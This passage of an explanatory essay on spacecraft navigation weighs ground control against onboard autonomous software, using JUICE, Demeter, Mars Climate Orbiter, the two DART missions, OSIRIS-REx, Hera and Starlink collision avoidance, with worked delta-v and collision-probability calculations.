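in a day, and to about 173 kilometres in 200 days. The same arithmetic gives the size of a correction. JUICE's burn came 28.8 days before the Moon flyby, and over that time a change of 3.8 centimetres a second moves a spacecraft 94 kilometres, close to the error the team needed to remove. Waiting two weeks would have doubled the burn to 7.6 centimetres a second. Correcting the error after both flybys would have taken well over 100 metres a second.

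The rocket equation converts delta-v into propellant:

Δv = *I* × *g* × ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the spacecraft's mass before and after the burn, *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared, and *I* is the specific impulse, which measures how much push an engine gets from each kilogram of propellant. For a 1,000-kilogram spacecraft, a specific impulse of 220 seconds and a burn of 10 metres a second, the propellant used is

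*m*₀ − *m*₁ = 1,000 × [1 − exp(−10 / (220 × 9.81))] ≈ 4.6 kg

Correcting a 173-kilometre error 200 days ahead takes a velocity change of 1 centimetre per second, which uses about 5 grams of propellant. Waiting until one day is left raises this to 2 metres per second and nearly a kilogram of propellant.

Delaying a correction burn is sometimes better, because navigators have less data early on and the burn adds an error of its own, which grows with time. JUICE's team allowed for an error of up to 6 millimetres a second in its small correction, which could put the spacecraft 15 kilometres off by the flyby. Combined with the existing uncertainty of 11 kilometres, that gives √(11² + 15²), or about 19 kilometres, the uncertainty the team predicted after the burn.

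For the same reason, the team cancelled all remaining burns before the flyby. The path was about 2 kilometres off, and leaving it uncorrected would add roughly 2 metres a second to the corrections needed afterwards. The team accepted that small addition rather than risk disturbing a good trajectory just before the Moon. In total, JUICE needed about 3.4 metres a second of corrections, out of a budget of 75.

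### Demeter's four years of onboard corrections

On some satellites, software makes the routine orbit corrections. The French space agency CNES launched Demeter, a small research satellite, into low Earth orbit in June 2004. Lamy, Julien and Flamenbaum report in *Four Year Experience of Operational Implementation of Autonomous Orbit Control* that between April 2005 and August 2009 the satellite made 219 burns that its own software had planned.

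On the DEMETER satellite, a GPS receiver estimated the orbit, and software inside the receiver calculated the time and size of the next burn. Lamy, Charmeau and colleagues explain in *Experiment of Autonomous Orbit Control on the DEMETER Satellite* that CNES put the software there to limit the effects on the rest of the satellite. A program in another unit checked the result and turned it into thruster commands, and a separate safeguard could block unwanted burns. For the first nine months, the software calculated burns but did not carry them out.

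Ground operators still chose Demeter's target orbit. They also set the time slots for burns, normally no more than two a week, and limited each burn to 11 millimetres a second. These limits kept the satellite where ground stations expected it. In low orbit, a burn along the direction of travel changes the time each orbit takes, so the satellite drifts from its predicted position at about three times the burn's delta-v. After a burn of 11 millimetres a second, it would drift nearly 3 kilometres a day and reach the 500-metre error CNES allowed in about four hours, so the slots had to be close to ground contacts.

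The system had three software anomalies in four years. In the most alarming one, the program that wrote the thruster commands rounded a very short burn down to zero seconds, which the GPS receiver treated as a burn that never ended. The receiver's position estimate drifted from the true position, but the orbit-control software detected the poor data and stopped planning burns. The command-writing program also treated 2009 as a leap year and put the wrong dates on its commands. Lamy and colleagues report that the anomalies only prevented burns and never caused a harmful one.

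Stopping is not always safe, however. In December 2006, a magnetic storm suddenly increased the drag on Demeter. The new measurements did not fit the software's model, so the software rejected them and stopped calculating burns. At the time, CNES was relying on it to keep Demeter clear of a formation of four other satellites. Operators had to reset the software with a command from the ground.

Lamy and colleagues recommend onboard control mainly for low orbits when the Sun is active, because drag then makes frequent corrections necessary. At 500 kilometres, a satellite may need three burns a week. Demeter is good evidence that software can make these corrections reliably within limits set from the ground. It is weaker evidence for missions that need precise orbit control, because Demeter's scientific work did not depend on it and missed burns did the mission little harm.

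### Five premises for ground authority

The argument for ground authority has five premises: the best data and computers are on Earth, there is usually time to use them, spent propellant cannot be replaced, a spacecraft may not detect a wrong burn, and a burn can affect others. Each premise is false for some missions.

Radio tracking from the ground has a large advantage over onboard navigation during the long cruise, far from any planet, but can lose it near the target. A spacecraft cannot do interferometry between two stations on Earth by itself, but it can navigate with its own images, as Deep Space 1 and DART did. The images directly measure the spacecraft's direction from a target, even when the target's own orbit is uncertain. A camera that measures angles to 5 millionths of a radian gives a sideways position to about 500 kilometres from 100 million kilometres away, and to 5 metres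 from 1,000 kilometres away.

Limited computing power is a weaker reason to keep decisions on Earth, since Demeter's orbit control ran inside a GPS receiver. Ground tracking also takes a lot of antenna time. If each session lasted nine hours, JUICE's eight-week campaign, including five days of continuous coverage, would have used nearly 600 hours, compared with about 180 on its normal schedule. A mission that can tolerate larger errors might reasonably accept less accurate onboard navigation to free antennas for other missions.

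When a spacecraft coasts for months between short burns, the ground team has time to plan each correction. Electric engines are a harder case because they may thrust for most of a flight. Suppose an engine produces a tenth of a newton on a 1,000-kilogram spacecraft, and the thrust is 1% too high. After a week, the velocity is off by 0.6 metres a second and the position by about 180 kilometres. Months before arrival, the ground team can correct the error by sending new thrust commands every week or so. Shortly before a flyby, the engine may not have enough time left to correct it. Software that could replan immediately would then be more useful than a better plan from the ground several days later.

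A mistaken burn wastes propellant, and undoing it uses as much again. But waiting for the ground can waste propellant too. Electric engines also use much less of it, needing only 0.34 kilograms for the 10-metre-a-second burn at a specific impulse of 3,000 seconds. Limiting the size of each burn also limits the damage from bad software. At 11 millimetres a second each, all 219 of Demeter's burns would have added up to 2.4 metres a second. The risk of wasting propellant therefore justifies ground control of large burns, but a size limit may be enough for small ones.

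A wrong burn can be hard to detect on board because accelerometers cannot sense gravity. They can confirm that the engine changed the velocity by 10 metres a second, but not that this was the right change. To check that, the spacecraft needs an independent measurement of its position. Demeter had one from GPS, and a probe near an asteroid can get one from its camera, but a probe in the middle of a long cruise usually depends on radio tracking from Earth.

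The last reason for keeping authority on the ground is that orbit corrections can affect other people's interests. Planetary protection rules limit the chance that a spacecraft will carry microbes from Earth to places such as Mars. For Curiosity, the chance that a failure on the way would cause an accidental impact on Mars could not exceed 1%. Its first correction therefore aimed at least 1,000 kilometres wide of the planet, and later burns moved its path closer. Lucy, a NASA mission to asteroids that share Jupiter's orbit, took a similar approach to its Earth flybys, keeping the chance of hitting the Earth below 1% if its thrusters stopped working after a correction.

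Software could apply such a rule. Lucy's navigators tested it by simulating 1,000 possible paths and checking that no more than ten entered the atmosphere. Deciding when the rules need to change would be much harder for software. Shortly after Lucy's launch, one of its two large solar arrays failed to latch open. McAdams, Stanbridge and colleagues describe in *Lucy Mission Design Strategy in a Dynamic Operations Environment* how the team cancelled the first two corrections and added a gentle burn of 1.25 metres a second to see how the loose array behaved. Engineers also raised the minimum altitude for the Earth flybys from 300 to 350 kilometres to reduce the air's twisting force on the spacecraft.

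This premise is the most durable of the five because better sensors and computers would not remove it. People have to answer for the risk to Earth or Mars even when software calculates the burn. But they can often exercise their authority by setting limits, as CNES did, instead of approving every correction.

### Mars Climate Orbiter's unused warnings

NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999, although the ground team had the tracking data, the computers and nine months to use them. The spacecraft passed too low over Mars on arrival and either broke up in the atmosphere or went into orbit around the Sun.

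The trouble began when the orbiter fired its thrusters to slow its reaction wheels. It had a solar array on only one side, so sunlight sped up the wheels unusually quickly. An early plan to flip the spacecraft every day would have cancelled the effect, but engineers dropped it without telling the navigators. The thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, and each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off its path.

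A program on the ground reported the strength of these pushes in pound-force seconds, but the navigation software treated the figures as newton-seconds. One pound-force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators' calculations included only 22% of each push. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) found that the spacecraft's own calculations of the pushes were correct. The spacecraft sent these results to Earth, but the navigators did not know this until long after launch. Comparing the two sets early in the flight might have exposed the mistake.

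The navigators saw signs of trouble. For the first four months, formatting errors made the ground program's files unusable, so the navigators relied on emails telling them when the thrusters fired. They started using corrected files in April, and within about a week they could tell that the files understated the pushes. They could not easily tell by how much, because most of each push was at right angles to the line of sight, where Doppler tracking cannot measure it directly. As the spacecraft approached Mars, estimates based on Doppler data alone consistently put its path closer to the planet than other estimates did.

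| Time | Lowest altitude over Mars |
|---|---|
| 8 September, when navigators designed the last planned correction | 226 km (target) |
| The week before arrival | 150–170 km |
| One hour before the engine burn | 110 km |
| Calculated after the loss | 57 km |

NASA believed the orbiter could survive at altitudes of 80 kilometres or higher. Every estimate made before arrival was above that, but each was lower than the last, which was a reason to distrust all of them.

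The team discussed a fifth correction to raise the path but did not make it. If we ignore Mars's gravity, a burn one day before arrival would have needed to change the velocity by about 2 metres a second to move the path by 170 kilometres. For a 629-kilogram spacecraft with the same specific impulse as before, that takes less than a kilogram of propellant. However, nobody had prepared or tested the burn, or agreed when to use it, and by then the stored sequence for entering orbit left no time to add it. Changing the orbit might also have delayed the orbiter's next task, relaying signals from Mars Polar Lander.

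The organisation of the work made the warnings easier to ignore. The navigators raised the problem by email instead of through the formal anomaly reporting system, which would have tracked it until someone resolved it. One navigator and a team leader handled the approach, while the operations group was running three missions at once. NASA also found a widespread belief that "Orbiting Mars is routine." According to The Space Review, managers would not respond to the navigators' concerns until they could "prove the probe was off course". Managers should instead have required proof that it was on course. The navigators could not explain the disagreement between their estimates, and that uncertainty alone was a good reason to prepare a correction that required so few resources.

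Teams on later missions have agreed on their rules in advance. JUICE's team would have made an emergency burn if the spacecraft could no longer reach Jupiter within the mission's limits, or if reaching it would require more than an extra 100 metres per second of velocity change. Curiosity's team decided beforehand how close to the target the estimated path had to be to skip the last planned correction. Under such rules, navigators can justify a burn without first explaining what went wrong.

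Moving the decision on board would not alone have saved Mars Climate Orbiter. Its software had the right figures for the thruster firings, but it would also have needed a way to measure the spacecraft's position relative to Mars. Ground teams already had enough information to find the mistake. On 27 September, four days after the loss, the navigators met the spacecraft engineers to discuss the discrepancies in their figures, and two days later the cause was clear.

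## Navigation by onboard software near a target

Radio tracking measures a spacecraft's position relative to Earth, which is not enough to hit, touch or dock with a small object whose own position is uncertain. NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) struck Dimorphos, the moon of the asteroid Didymos, in September 2022. Dimorphos is about 151 metres across, but navigators at first could predict the pair's position at impact only to within about 25 kilometres.

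Images from a spacecraft's camera get more precise as the spacecraft nears its target, so the most useful ones come last, when people on Earth may have too little time to use them.

Planning time, as well as signal delay, limits what ground teams can do near a target. They need hours to turn measurements into a tested burn, and even Curiosity's emergency plan allowed five hours. When DART reached Dimorphos, it was about 11 million kilometres from Earth, so a command and its reply took only 75 seconds. But its camera first detected Dimorphos 73 minutes before impact, which left too little time for ground teams to plan and test a burn using those images.

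### From an image to a thruster firing

Suppose a probe is flying towards a small asteroid at 6 kilometres a second. Its software takes an image and looks for groups of pixels brighter than a threshold. It rejects known stars and groups too small to be the asteroid, then calculates the centre of the group that remains. This may not be the asteroid's true centre. If the asteroid is spherical and the Sun lights half of the disc the probe sees, the centre of the lit area is 42% of the radius from the disc's centre. For Didymos, which is 730 metres across, the error is about 155 metres, so the software must correct for the angle of the sunlight.

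The asteroid's place in the image gives its direction relative to the camera. A star tracker supplies the camera's orientation, and together they give the asteroid's direction against the stars. The software has already predicted this direction from its last estimate of the probe's path. It then combines the two:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction)

The gain, *K*, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the new measurement gets. A higher gain lets the software correct a wrong prediction faster, but it also makes the estimate more sensitive to noise in each image. Real navigation software estimates position and velocity together, using several gains, but engineers face the same trade-off.

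Next, the software calculates a correction. If the probe is on course to hit the asteroid, the asteroid stays in the same direction against the stars. If the probe is going to miss, that direction drifts, at a rate in radians per second of

drift rate = miss distance / (speed × time left²)

The table shows this for a miss of 1.2 kilometres, roughly the distance between Didymos and Dimorphos, assuming each pixel covers 5 millionths of a radian.

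| Time left | Distance to asteroid | Time for the asteroid to drift one pixel | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 86,400 km | 86 minutes | 0.08 m/s |
| 1 hour | 21,600 km | 5 minutes | 0.33 m/s |
| 10 minutes | 3,600 km | 9 seconds | 2 m/s |
| 2 minutes | 720 km | 0.4 seconds | 10 m/s |

A spacecraft needs little propellant to correct a trajectory error four hours before it reaches the target, but the error is hard to detect that early. Even though the error is obvious two minutes before arrival, small thrusters may not be able to correct it in the time left.

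Before it fires the thrusters, the software compares the correction with limits set by the ground team, such as the largest burn allowed or the latest time for a manoeuvre. The next images show whether the correction worked, and the cycle repeats.

### Deep Space 1 and Deep Impact

NASA's Deep Space 1, launched in 1998 to test new technology, carried a JPL navigation program called AutoNav. A separate program, Remote Agent, planned the spacecraft's activities. During the cruise, AutoNav photographed distant asteroids against the stars. Each asteroid's known orbit and measured direction placed the spacecraft somewhere along a line, and lines from several asteroids gave its position. AutoNav then adjusted the ion engine's thrust. The ground team supplied the planned route, the asteroid orbits and the star catalogue.

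In AutoNav's first close encounter, in July 1999, Deep Space 1 passed about 26 kilometres from the asteroid Braille. The asteroid looked fainter to the camera than the team had expected, so AutoNav failed to find it in the last images before the flyby and the camera pointed the wrong way. The software depended on an assumption about the asteroid's brightness that nobody could check until it was too late to change it. At Comet Borrelly in September 2001, AutoNav kept the nucleus in view as the spacecraft passed about 2,200 kilometres away.

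Deep Impact used a version of AutoNav to hit Comet Tempel 1 in July 2005. Ground navigators put the spacecraft on a collision course and released its impactor a day before the collision. The main spacecraft then moved aside to observe the impact. AutoNav took over the impactor's navigation two hours before the collision. The ground team had fixed the times of three possible corrections, at 90, 35 and 12.5 minutes before impact, and AutoNav calculated their size and direction. It also chose a sunlit aim point that would be visible from the main spacecraft.

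Signals took more than seven minutes each way, so if the impactor had sent an image to Earth just before its last correction, even an instant reply would have arrived after the collision. Changing the impactor's velocity by 2 metres a second at that point would move the impact by 1.5 kilometres, a useful distance on a nucleus about 6 kilometres across.

### DART's last four hours

DART's target was much smaller and was next to a larger asteroid, Didymos, that could mislead the software. From 27 August 2022, a month before impact, DART's camera photographed Didymos every five hours. Navigators on the ground used the images to improve their estimates of Didymos's orbit and the spacecraft's path, and planned the course corrections. Without this work, DART would have missed, because the orbit was too uncertain before launch.

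A program called SMART Nav took control of the DART spacecraft at 19:09:24 UTC on 26 September, four hours and five minutes before impact with Dimorphos. According to NASA's *SMART Nav*, DART was between 87,000 and 98,000 kilometres from Dimorphos four hours before impact, and its camera showed only a few dim dots. The program had to follow the larger asteroid, Didymos, first because it could not yet distinguish Dimorphos, its moon.

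| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 hours 5 minutes | SMART Nav takes control |
| 73 minutes | SMART Nav first detects Dimorphos |
| 50 minutes | It begins steering towards Dimorphos |
| 2.5 minutes | It stops manoeuvring |
| 0 | DART hits Dimorphos, about 25 metres from its centre |

The ground team had written the rule for switching targets, which told the software to steer for Didymos until it could reliably detect Dimorphos. In flight, DART made no manoeuvres until after the switch, as happened in only about 14% of the team's simulations. The first manoeuvre then lasted more than ten minutes, and the thrusters fired for almost 29 minutes in total. The team had also decided when the software should stop firing them. Further firings might have improved the aim slightly, but they would have shaken the camera and blurred the final images. With two and a half minutes left, a velocity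 error of 0.1 metres a second moves the impact by only 15 metres.

Tests before the impact showed that a heater slightly warped the panel holding the camera and the star tracker, which changed the angle between them. The software would have treated this change as movement of the asteroid, and better image processing could not have solved the problem. Engineers simulated the impact with and without a stable alignment to measure the effect. They also took more than 5,000 calibration images of Jupiter and its moons, and used Europa's emergence from behind Jupiter to practise finding Dimorphos beside Didymos.

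DART is strong evidence that software can steer to a small target it first detects about an hour before arrival. The task was unusually simple in one respect, because DART needed little information about its distance from Dimorphos. A spacecraft that has to touch a surface gently needs to measure its height and speed as well as its direction.

### OSIRIS-REx and the map of Bennu

NASA's OSIRIS-REx touched the asteroid Bennu for a few seconds in October 2020 to collect a sample. Its designers had expected areas of smooth ground and required the spacecraft to reach a site with a radius of 25 metres. When it arrived in 2018, the surface turned out to be covered in boulders, and the largest safe sites had a radius of no more than 8 metres, about a tenth of the planned area.

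The team originally planned to update the spacecraft's estimated position during the descent with a laser that measured the distance to the surface. They switched to Natural Feature Tracking, a system that Lockheed Martin had invented and that also measures sideways position well. Engineers on the ground built three-dimensional models of Bennu's terrain from images and selected a catalogue of recognisable features. *Autonomous navigation performance using natural feature tracking* explains that the onboard software used the models to draw how each feature should look, then searched the latest image for the closest match.

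Because the software had the terrain's dimensions, several matches gave distance as well as direction. If two rocks known to be 10 metres apart appeared about a tenth of a radian apart, the spacecraft was about 100 metres above them. The software used the spacecraft's updated position and velocity to adjust the last two burns of the descent, about 125 and 54 metres above the surface. A signal took more than 18 minutes to reach Earth, so the ground team could not intervene in time.

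The team had also drawn a hazard map of the site, marking boulders, craters and slopes. During the descent, the software predicted where the spacecraft would touch and looked up that point on the map. According to NASA's *Natural Feature Tracking*, the spacecraft would continue if the point was green, and fire its thrusters and back away (a "wave-off") if it was yellow or red. The software made this decision about 5 metres above the surface.

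A mistaken wave-off would have been less serious than Akatsuki's abort at Venus, because OSIRIS-REx carried enough nitrogen gas for three sampling attempts. The software could therefore use a strict limit and leave people to plan another descent after a wave-off. No wave-off was needed, and *Contact with Bennu!* (2022) reports that the spacecraft touched down within a metre of its target and collected a sample on the first attempt.

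The software could avoid only the hazards already on the map, because it did not look for new ones on the way down. The map also recorded the shape of the ground but not its strength. Bennu's surface turned out to be so loose that the sampling arm sank almost half a metre before the thrusters pushed the spacecraft away. The planned departure still worked because it did not depend on firm ground.

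### Hera's early start in 2026

Software navigated DART and OSIRIS-REx for a few hours at a time. Hera, a European Space Agency (ESA) spacecraft sent to study the damage DART did, is designed to navigate by software much more often, but ground navigators still controlled its arrival. ESA's *Finding Hera's way* (2026) describes a team of about ten people per shift preparing for a 93-minute braking burn on 15 October and a shorter burn a week later. Hera then began its survey from 25 to 30 kilometres away.

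ESA originally planned to switch on Hera's full autonomous navigation only near the end of the mission. GMV, which leads work on the navigation system, announced on 30 November that ESA had brought this forward by several months after tests on the way to Didymos went well. Soon after launch, Hera had used Earth and the Moon as practice targets, and in March 2025 it tracked surface features during a flyby of Mars. ESA's *Deep space first* reports that Hera has fired its thrusters to change course without supervision from the ground, a first for a European deep-space mission.

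When Hera flies close to the asteroids, small errors in its predicted path can leave the camera pointing at empty space. This is a stronger argument for onboard autonomy than the signal delay, which GMV presents as the reason Hera needs it. The delay is a weak argument for the early part of the survey, because a command and its reply took 21.5 minutes with Hera about 193.5 million kilometres from Earth, while a spacecraft drifting at 10 centimetres a second needs almost three days to cover 25 kilometres. According to ESA's *Cruise control* (2026), Hera can keep its camera on either asteroid even when its path differs from the plan, and can fly away if it detects a risk of collision. Rosetta, ESA's earlier comet mission, could not keep its target in view like this.

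From a distance, Hera's onboard software navigates by comparing the outline of Didymos with a sphere. Within about 10 kilometres, according to ESA's *Virtual flying lessons for Hera asteroid mission*, it switches to using the average position of the sunlit pixels on Dimorphos, because that body's shape is too irregular and uncertain for the first method.

ESA had to do much of the preparation after launch. To meet the October 2024 launch date, it launched Hera without the full software for detecting and recovering from faults, and controllers watched the spacecraft closely until that software was ready. Testing the asteroid software took more than a year and a half, including 50 days of tests on the ground, before controllers uploaded it in July 2026. Hera's early images then showed a flattened, tumbling Dimorphos and hundreds of unknown boulders around the pair. Some of the test conditions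 may therefore need revising, which is a good reason to start far from the asteroids and approach gradually.

### The 2005 DART collision

An earlier NASA spacecraft, also called DART, shows what can happen when the position estimate is wrong. The Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology went into low Earth orbit on 15 April 2005 for a 24-hour mission to approach MUBLCOM, an old communications satellite, and manoeuvre around it. Orbital Sciences Corporation built DART without any means of receiving commands. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, this was "considered philosophically consistent" with a demonstration of autonomy.

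The first eight hours went as planned, although operators noticed irregularities in the navigation data. When DART left its waiting orbit, about 40 kilometres behind MUBLCOM, operators saw it using far more propellant than expected. They realised that the mission would probably end early but could not intervene.

The trouble came from how the software handled disagreements between its estimated and measured positions. When the two differed too much, the software discarded its estimate and restarted from the main GPS receiver's measurements. The receiver's velocity measurement was wrong by about 0.6 metres a second, so the new estimate began to drift at once, until the difference grew large enough to force another reset. This happened about every three minutes for the rest of the mission. The guidance software kept firing thrusters in response to the false estimates, which wasted propellant.

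A higher gain would have broken the cycle. Consider a simplified filter that takes a measurement every second and corrects only position, while a velocity error of 0.6 metres a second stays in its predictions. The position error settles at

0.6 × (1 − *K*) / *K* metres

The error is 5.4 metres with a gain of 0.1 and 59 metres with a gain of 0.01. DART's filter was more complicated, but the resets stopped repeating when investigators replayed test data with the original, higher gain.

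The team had lowered the gain shortly before launch. After engineers fixed a missing unit conversion in a simulation, its results suggested that a lower gain would work better. Because of schedule pressure, the team did not test the change properly on the flight hardware and software. The simulation also modelled the GPS receiver's velocity measurements as perfect. The receiver's error was a known bug, but nobody had put the correction into the software, and most of the team believed the navigation software did not use that measurement. The design was supposed to tolerate velocity errors of up to 2 metres a second, more than three times the actual error.

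These faults alone would have ended the mission early, but the collision also required a badly chosen switching rule. DART had a laser sensor that could measure MUBLCOM's direction from a few hundred metres away and its distance from within 200 metres. The software would use the distance only after the spacecraft passed through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius, 200 metres behind the satellite. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 metres, so the software never used the distance measurements.

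The laser sensor therefore kept supplying an accurate direction but no distance, and the guidance software steered DART straight at MUBLCOM without controlling its approach. The collision-avoidance software activated 83 seconds before impact, but it used the same wrong position and velocity as the guidance software. At impact, DART was moving towards the satellite at 1.5 metres a second, while its navigation software calculated that it was 130 metres away and retreating at 0.3 metres a second.

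Almost four minutes later, DART calculated that its propellant was nearly gone and began its planned departure. About 30% was still left, but the software had also overestimated how fast DART was using propellant. Operators did not yet know about the collision. MUBLCOM survived without significant damage, in a slightly higher orbit, and resumed work after an automatic reset. DART met none of its 14 requirements for operations near the satellite.

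The case for leaving a command receiver off DART was weak. The rendezvous could still have fully tested autonomy if operators had been able to stop it but not steer the spacecraft. Signal delay was negligible, and signs of trouble appeared well before the collision. Operators might still have acted too late, since contact with a satellite in low orbit comes in short passes and propellant use alone did not show how close DART was to MUBLCOM. But they would not have needed to understand the fault to order DART to back away while the two were still kilometres apart.

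NASA's investigators recommended that future spacecraft of this kind detect collision risks with sensors completely independent of their main navigation sensors. They also found that the team had studied what would happen if a navigation sensor stopped working, but not what would happen if it kept working and gave slightly wrong measurements, as the GPS receiver did.

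## Collision avoidance in Earth orbit

Most close approaches in Earth orbit are accidental, unlike that of NASA's DART spacecraft, which was deliberately sent towards another satellite in 2005. The other object is either debris or a satellite whose operator may not know about the encounter. In low orbit the two can meet at up to 15 kilometres a second. A collision at that speed destroys both and leaves fragments that threaten other satellites near that altitude.

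Tracking usually reveals a close approach days ahead, and signal delay is negligible. Operators have therefore traditionally approved each avoidance burn themselves, as ground teams do for deep-space missions. SpaceX instead lets software make these decisions for Starlink, its network of more than 11,000 internet satellites. The number of decisions is a stronger reason to automate them than the time available for each one.

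### From a warning to a burn

The US Space Force tracks satellites and debris and keeps a catalogue of their orbits. Operators supply the predicted paths of their own satellites, including planned burns, which tracking cannot reveal in advance. According to Newman and Hejduk's *Automating Maneuvers* (2024), a Space Force squadron compares these paths with the catalogue every eight hours. Its software surrounds each satellite with an imaginary volume and moves the volume along the predicted path, typically for the week ahead. If another object comes too close, the squadron sends the operator a warning called a conjunction data message. The message gives both objects' predicted positions and velocities at closest approach, and the uncertainty in each.

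The squadron was producing about 600,000 of these messages a day in 2023, three times the rate in 2020, according to DLR's *Collision avoidance*. Most describe harmless passes, so the operator next calculates the probability of a collision. Let *d* be the predicted miss distance, *R* the combined radius of the two objects, and *σ* the uncertainty in their relative position. If *σ* is much larger than *R* and the same in all directions, the probability is about

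*P* = (*R*² / 2*σ*²) × exp(−*d*² / 2*σ*²)

Suppose *R* is 10 metres and *d* is 300 metres. With an uncertainty of 50 metres, the probability of collision is about 1 in 3 billion. With an uncertainty of 200 metres, it rises to 1 in 2,500, because the objects might be much closer than predicted. At 1 kilometre of uncertainty, it falls to 1 in 21,000, because the objects' possible positions are spread over a much larger area. A low probability can therefore mean either a safe pass or poor data. Newman and Hejduk advise operators to check data quality before acting, since a burn based on a bad orbit estimate can make a collision more likely.

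Most operators plan a burn when the probability of a collision exceeds 1 in 10,000. A burn that changes a satellite's speed by 1 centimetre per second, made 12 hours before the predicted encounter, shifts the satellite about 1.3 kilometres along its orbit, so it crosses the other object's path early or late. In a head-on encounter, this shift changes only where the two meet, so the operator has to change the satellite's height instead. Operators can wait for better tracking data, which may show that no burn is necessary, but a later burn usually has to be larger.

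Finally, the operator sends the new path to be checked against the catalogue again, because avoiding one object can bring the satellite close to another. Asianet Newsable's *Earth's Orbit Getting Too Crowded?* reports that India's operators revised 82 burn plans for low-orbit satellites in 2025 after such checks, which covered both routine and avoidance burns.

### What Starlink's software decides

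Starlink's software makes most of these decisions on the satellite. *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, by Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, describes how the system worked in 2023. About every ten minutes, each satellite estimated its position and predicted its path for the next 48 hours. If the predicted path left the satellite's assigned region, the software planned a burn to keep it there.

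The software then compares the path with warning messages from the ground. SpaceX asks the Space Force to screen an unusually large volume around each satellite, so the messages describe many objects that would pass at a safe distance. The software can therefore test a new path against nearby objects without consulting the ground. If a path is too risky, the software changes it and tests again until the risk is below the threshold.

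For a satellite at its working altitude, the software stops changing routine burns 12 hours before they start. After that, only the collision-avoidance program can change the plan.

| Step | Traditional operator | Starlink |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking other objects | Space Force, on the ground | Space Force, plus Starlink's own star trackers |
| Predicting the satellite's path | Ground team | Onboard software; ground computers prepare the version that SpaceX shares |
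| Calculating the risk | Ground analysts | Onboard software |
| Approving a burn | People, case by case | Onboard software, using SpaceX's threshold |
| Checking the changed path | Ground, through a new comparison with the catalogue | Onboard software, using stored warnings, followed by a comparison on the ground |

Newman and Hejduk argue that the location of the computer matters little when satellites are in almost continuous contact with the ground. They think it matters more whether the software has current information about other operators' satellites and whether a person approves each action.

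### Why large fleets need lower thresholds

If an operator ignores *n* independent encounters, each with a collision probability *p*, the chance of at least one collision is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Ignoring 10,000 encounters that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of collision gives a 63% chance of at least one collision. If each encounter has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, the overall chance is 1%.

A threshold that is reasonable for one satellite can therefore be dangerous for a fleet. A satellite that doesn't maneuver for ten encounters a year, each with a collision probability just under 1 in 10,000, has about a 0.1% annual risk of collision. A fleet of 10,000 such satellites would be expected to have about ten collisions a year. The actual number would be lower because most encounters below the threshold are well below it, but the risk still grows with the size of the fleet.

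SpaceX (2026) told the US Federal Communications Commission that its satellites now move when the probability of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million. The formula for *P* gives the resulting increase in the number of burns. The table again assumes that the combined radius is 10 metres and that the number of objects passing within a given distance grows with the square of that distance.

| Position uncertainty | Distance that triggers a burn at 1 in 10,000 | Distance at 3 in 10 million | Increase in burns |
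|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 280 m | 440 m | 2.5 times |
| 300 m | 560 m | 1,160 m | 4.4 times |
| 1 km | none | 3,200 m | from zero |

The lower threshold has the greatest effect on encounters with poorly tracked objects. With better tracking and shared flight paths, SpaceX could therefore make fewer burns without changing its threshold.

Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance burns in the six months to 31 May 2026, or about 1,140 a day, one every 76 seconds. If each review took an analyst an hour, SpaceX would need more than 140 analysts working eight-hour shifts every day. Asianet Newsable reports that India's satellites received more than 150,000 alerts in 2025 but made 18 avoidance burns. That is about one burn every 20 days, so a small team can review each case carefully.

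Starlink's count of collision-avoidance maneuvers is a poor measure of how dangerous low Earth orbit has become. The half-yearly count rose from 50,666 to 144,404 in the period ending in May 2025, according to Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025). But SpaceX had also lowered its threshold for maneuvering, which makes the increase hard to interpret, as de Selding points out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*.

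Nearly all of these burns avoid encounters that would have been harmless. If each of the latest 207,152 burns had removed a risk of 3 in 10 million, they would have prevented an average of 0.06 collisions in total. Some of the risks were larger, so the real benefit was probably greater. SpaceX may well consider the propellant worth using, but each burn also changes a path that other operators must account for.

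### When both satellites can move

Unlike debris, another satellite might manoeuvre too, so the two operators have to agree on which satellite moves, and the other has to stay on its predicted path. Suppose two satellites are due to pass 50 metres apart, and each operator raises its satellite by 350 metres, expecting the other to stay on course. The satellites will still pass 50 metres apart.

In 2019, satellite operators made such agreements by email. That August, US tracking data showed that Aeolus, an ESA satellite that measured winds, might come close to Starlink 44 on 2 September. ESA contacted SpaceX on 28 August, and within a day SpaceX replied that it did not plan to move its satellite. SpacePolicyOnline's *ESA Urges Automated Satellite Collision Avoidance Systems After Aeolus/Starlink Maneuver* quotes SpaceX as saying that the probability of a collision was then about 1 in 50,000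 and that neither side thought a burn was necessary.

The collision probability passed ESA's threshold of 1 in 10,000 on the evening of 29 August and eventually exceeded 1 in 1,000. SpaceX said that a bug in its paging system kept its operator from seeing the later messages. On 1 September ESA decided to raise Aeolus by 350 metres. The satellite fired its thrusters the next morning, half an orbit before the predicted encounter, and contacted the ground about half an hour after the encounter (ESA, 2019). At Aeolus's altitude, raising the orbit by that much took a delta-v of about 10 centimetres a second.

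*The Engineer* noted that there was no rule for which satellite should give way, although Aeolus had been in its orbit nine months longer than Starlink 44. Holger Krag, ESA's head of space safety, called negotiation by email "archaic" and asked for traffic rules and automated coordination. The case supports automatic messages more strongly than automatic burns. ESA could act safely because SpaceX's early reply meant Starlink 44 would stay on its predicted path. Moving Starlink 44 automatically without notifying ESA could have made the encounter more dangerous.

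Under a later formal agreement between NASA and SpaceX, SpaceX moves any of its satellites that comes too close to a NASA satellite, while NASA announces its burns at least 24 hours ahead and does not change them. Hejduk and colleagues consider this workable, but it depends on NASA giving up late changes. If two fleets both plan burns a few hours ahead, each may maneuver before receiving the other's plans. Even if only one fleet is responsible for avoiding collisions, the other might make a routine burn at the same time.

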